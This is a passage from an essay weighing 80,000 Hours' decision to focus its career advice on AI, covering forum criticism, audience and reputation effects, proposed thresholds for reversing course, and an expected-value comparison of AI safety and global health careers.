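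Jason makes a good point. An adviser can write "we think AI is the top priority" on its front page and still help a visitor who wants to work on malaria. Honesty is a reason to publish a ranking, which 80,000 Hours had done since 2016, but it isn't a reason to stop writing about everything else. The reason to stop has to be that the writers have limited time, and it is a good reason only if another article on AI would do more good than the first decent article on a subject nobody else covers.

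### The readers a narrow adviser may lose

Romain Barbe, who co-founded a French organisation that promotes effective giving, found 80,000 Hours while looking for ways to do good through work. Barbe would have skipped a website about AI, but came to see existential risk as a top priority after reading more widely, and in 2024 gave more to AI than to any other cause. If many people are like Barbe, a broad website may recruit more people to AI safety than one that covers only AI.

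Noah Birnbaum, who helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago, expected the group to stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for advice. This could matter a great deal, because newcomers often start there. In a review covering 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that 59 per cent of respondents to a 2024 survey of effective altruists said the organisation was important to their getting involved, a higher share than for anything else. But the survey reached only people who had joined, and some of them would probably have joined without 80,000 Hours.

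Arden Koehler, who runs 80,000 Hours' website, thought its audience might well shrink, but hoped to attract older people and others who respond to urgency. The early figures are mixed. By the time of the review, people had spent more than twice as many hours with 80,000 Hours' material in 2025 as in all of 2024, mostly because of video. One film about a scenario called AI 2027 had 5.1 million views. Website visits fell in 2025, which 80,000 Hours blamed mainly on its own cuts to marketing. We can't tell from these figures how many people like Barbe went elsewhere, and gaining viewers for a film about AI doesn't make up for losing students who wanted advice on global health.

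The adviser may also be wrong about AI. One forum user, zdgroff, works on AI full-time and thinks it is probably the top cause, but still objected to a central organisation going "all-in on a single cause" under so much uncertainty. Another, JWS, wanted the 80,000 Hours podcast to invite more thoughtful sceptics, partly because an organisation that talks mainly to people who agree with it will be slow to find its mistakes. This seems right, and 80,000 Hours could do it without covering more causes.

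### Reputation, separate brands and a way back

Håkon Harnes asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' reputation if AI levelled off at impressive but not transformative abilities. Koehler acknowledged the risk, but said that slow progress would probably be better for the world even if it reduced the organisation's impact, and that Koehler would still be glad to have stated the staff's uncertain view when they held it. Siebe Rozendal pointed out that people seldom consider the credit 80,000 Hours could gain for having been right early. AI hasn't levelled off since then, so the worry has become less pressing, but 80,000 Hours could still lose credibility if powerful AI arrives and turns out to be fairly safe.

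A commenter on the forum post *how i hope the ea community will respond to the ai bubble* accepted some loss of credibility from overestimating how soon AGI will arrive. The commenter thought even a 10 per cent chance that current methods lead to AGI was more than enough to justify the work. That is a good argument for many people to work on AI, but a weaker one for an adviser to cover little else. The commenter also wished that effective altruism were a bigger movement, so that it could hedge more.

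Several people would have preferred two organisations. Rockwell wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AI project under a new name and keep its existing name for a broad service, arguing that no newcomer could quickly replace thirteen years of trust and search rankings. Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours replied that the staff had considered a separate website, but the real decision was how to use the people and resources they already had. Fenwick later said the organisation had been moving towards AI for years, so it had no separate non-AI part to spin off.

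Jakob Lohmar argued that some organisation should give advice across causes, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate. Jason applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that some organisation should give excellent advice on it right now, and that perhaps only 80,000 Hours could do so quickly. If both are right, 80,000 Hours should take whichever job others would find harder.

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, suggested that Probably Good was well suited to take on much of the broader work. Probably Good has grown a lot since, but from a much smaller base than 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours had about 560,000 newsletter subscribers at the end of 2024, after heavy spending on advertising, and held about 1,300 advising calls that year. Probably Good had 13,000 subscribers and had held 500 calls by May 2026. The gap in personal advice is smaller than it looks from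 these figures, because 80,000 Hours' advisers already favoured people interested in its top problems, AI above all.

In its announcement, 80,000 Hours said it was "taking a bet" and planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. One commenter asked when it would identify these signs and whether it would publish them. Another, untanglerfish, proposed that it publicly commit to returning to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated sum, or if AI systems failed a stated test by 2030. Neither had received an answer by early April 2025. The strategy 80,000 Hours published in May 2026 sets no thresholds for changing course.

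Good thresholds are hard to write. David Mathers complained that the announcement relied on a public forecast of AGI with a test that an AI system could pass by doing well on a few benchmarks and assembling a complicated model car. Bowerman agreed that it was a mediocre measure. A commitment tied to such a test could keep 80,000 Hours focused on AI too long or end that focus too early, and a test of timelines alone would miss evidence that AI was safer than expected. Still, when 80,000 Hours pushed back its AGI forecast in January 2026, even a rough threshold would have let readers see whether the delay was long enough to matter.

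### Whether short timelines make other causes useless

Some effective altruists go further than 80,000 Hours and claim that work on other causes is nearly useless if transformative AI is only a few years away. There are three main arguments for this.

One argument for concentrating on AI is that superintelligent AI, if it does what we want, will solve the other problems for us. On this view, there is little reason to pay for bed nets if AI is about to eradicate malaria. But bed nets save lives in the years before that happens, and a cure also has to reach patients. Good HIV drugs already exist, and patients still lose access to them when a government cuts the funding.

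Factory farming would be harder for AI to end than malaria. AI might make meat grown from animal cells cheaper than chicken, but companies would have to build plants to produce it, and people would have to be willing to eat it. Meat producers can also use AI to make their farms more profitable, whereas no industry defends malaria. An AI system that follows human preferences might not act against factory farms, since most people buy from them. If AI designed the new plants and investors built many at once, the change could take only a few years, though this would affect the supply of meat more than people's tastes or the law.

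The strength of a second argument, that AI will kill everyone and so nothing else matters, depends on how likely that is. Nuclear war would also destroy most of what other work achieves, yet few people conclude that everybody should work on preventing it. If the risk from AI is 10 per cent, a health programme whose benefits all came after the danger had passed would keep 90 per cent of its expected value, and one that saves lives next year would keep nearly all of it. Someone who puts the risk at 90 per cent has a much better reason to give up other work.

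The remaining argument for concentrating on AI is that it will change the world so unpredictably that people working on other causes should save their money and wait. This uncertainty is a better reason to prefer projects that produce results soon, in any field, than to work only on AI. Experts leave a field that stops employing them, and some knowledge will stay useful, such as whether chickens suffer and from what. The uncertainty also affects AI safety, where a law or a training method may be out of date within a few years.

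These replies show that other causes aren't useless, but the better argument for concentrating on AI is only that AI work is more valuable. Malaria work could be as valuable as ever, and AI work could still be worth ten times as much. The prospect of AI could also halve the value of a project without destroying it. 80,000 Hours makes the comparative argument. In the forum thread, Fenwick called it "incredibly valuable" that work to reduce existing suffering continues, and wrote only that 80,000 Hours' own next efforts would do the most good on AI.

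### One career and a hundred careers

The comparison can come out differently for different readers. In an example with invented numbers, a reader thinks one moral view has a 40 per cent chance of being right and another has a 60 per cent chance. On the first view, a career in AI safety is worth 100 and a career in global health is worth 1. On the second, the AI career is worth nothing and the health career is worth 10.

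| Career | First view (40%) | Second view (60%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, good fit | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| AI safety, poor fit | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Global health | 1 | 10 | 6.4 |

AI comes out ahead of health, 40 to 6.4, even though the reader thinks the second view is more likely. But if the reader is badly suited to AI work and would achieve only a tenth as much, the AI figure falls to 4. Health comes out ahead whenever poor fit cuts the reader's impact in AI below 16 per cent of what it would otherwise be.

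A tenfold difference is large but believable, especially if, as 80,000 Hours assumes, a few people have most of the impact in the most important areas. Temperament can matter as much as talent. In the forum thread, a commenter called huw expected to be decent at AI safety work but had decided against it, partly because "it would totally fry my nerves". Koehler replied that this was one reason 80,000 Hours doesn't recommend the work to everyone.

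The calculation also assumes that a unit of value means the same thing on both moral views, but there is no agreed way to convert between them. AI comes out ahead in the good-fit case because the numbers are larger on the first view. zdgroff raised a related worry that putting existential risk above everything else may require "fanatical" reasoning, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs any ordinary good. Koehler thought the risks from AI were high enough to make such reasoning unnecessary, though readers might have to care somewhat about future beings. A reader who rejects the conversion might follow the more likely view and choose health, even with a good fit for AI.

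Worldview diversification avoids relying entirely on one view, but it is awkward for a single person. Someone who splits the week evenly between AI policy and malaria will usually know less about each than a specialist does, and have fewer useful contacts. People can donate to a second cause or change fields later, but most of a career's value comes from staying with something long enough to get good at it. A hundred readers, however, can cover several causes between them even if each one specialises.

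Suppose that 100 readers share the beliefs in the example, and that 80 of them suit AI work and 20 don't. If they all go into AI, they produce 8,200 units of value on the first view and none on the second. If the 20 go into health instead, the group produces 8,020 units on the first view, about 2 per cent less, and 200 on the second.

A broad website can easily lose more than it gains by moving the 20. Moving them adds only 48 units of expected value, and leading just two of the other 80 into health would lose 67. But one or two extra people like Barbe, who would have ignored a website about AI and later turn out to suit the work, could make up for that loss. Whether breadth is better overall depends on how many people a broad website diverts from AI and how many it brings in, and nobody has good figures for either.

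Diversification makes more sense as more people join a field, because the first recruits take the best opportunities. Critics of diversification reply that AI work is so valuable that even a late recruit does more good there than an early one elsewhere. That may be true on the first view in the example, but on the second, recruits to AI achieve nothing, however many there are.

Separate organisations such as 80,000 Hours and Probably Good can also divide the work, but only if readers learn that both exist. 80,000 Hours named Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers in its forum announcement, but a student who discovers 80,000 Hours through a film about AI is unlikely to have read that announcement.
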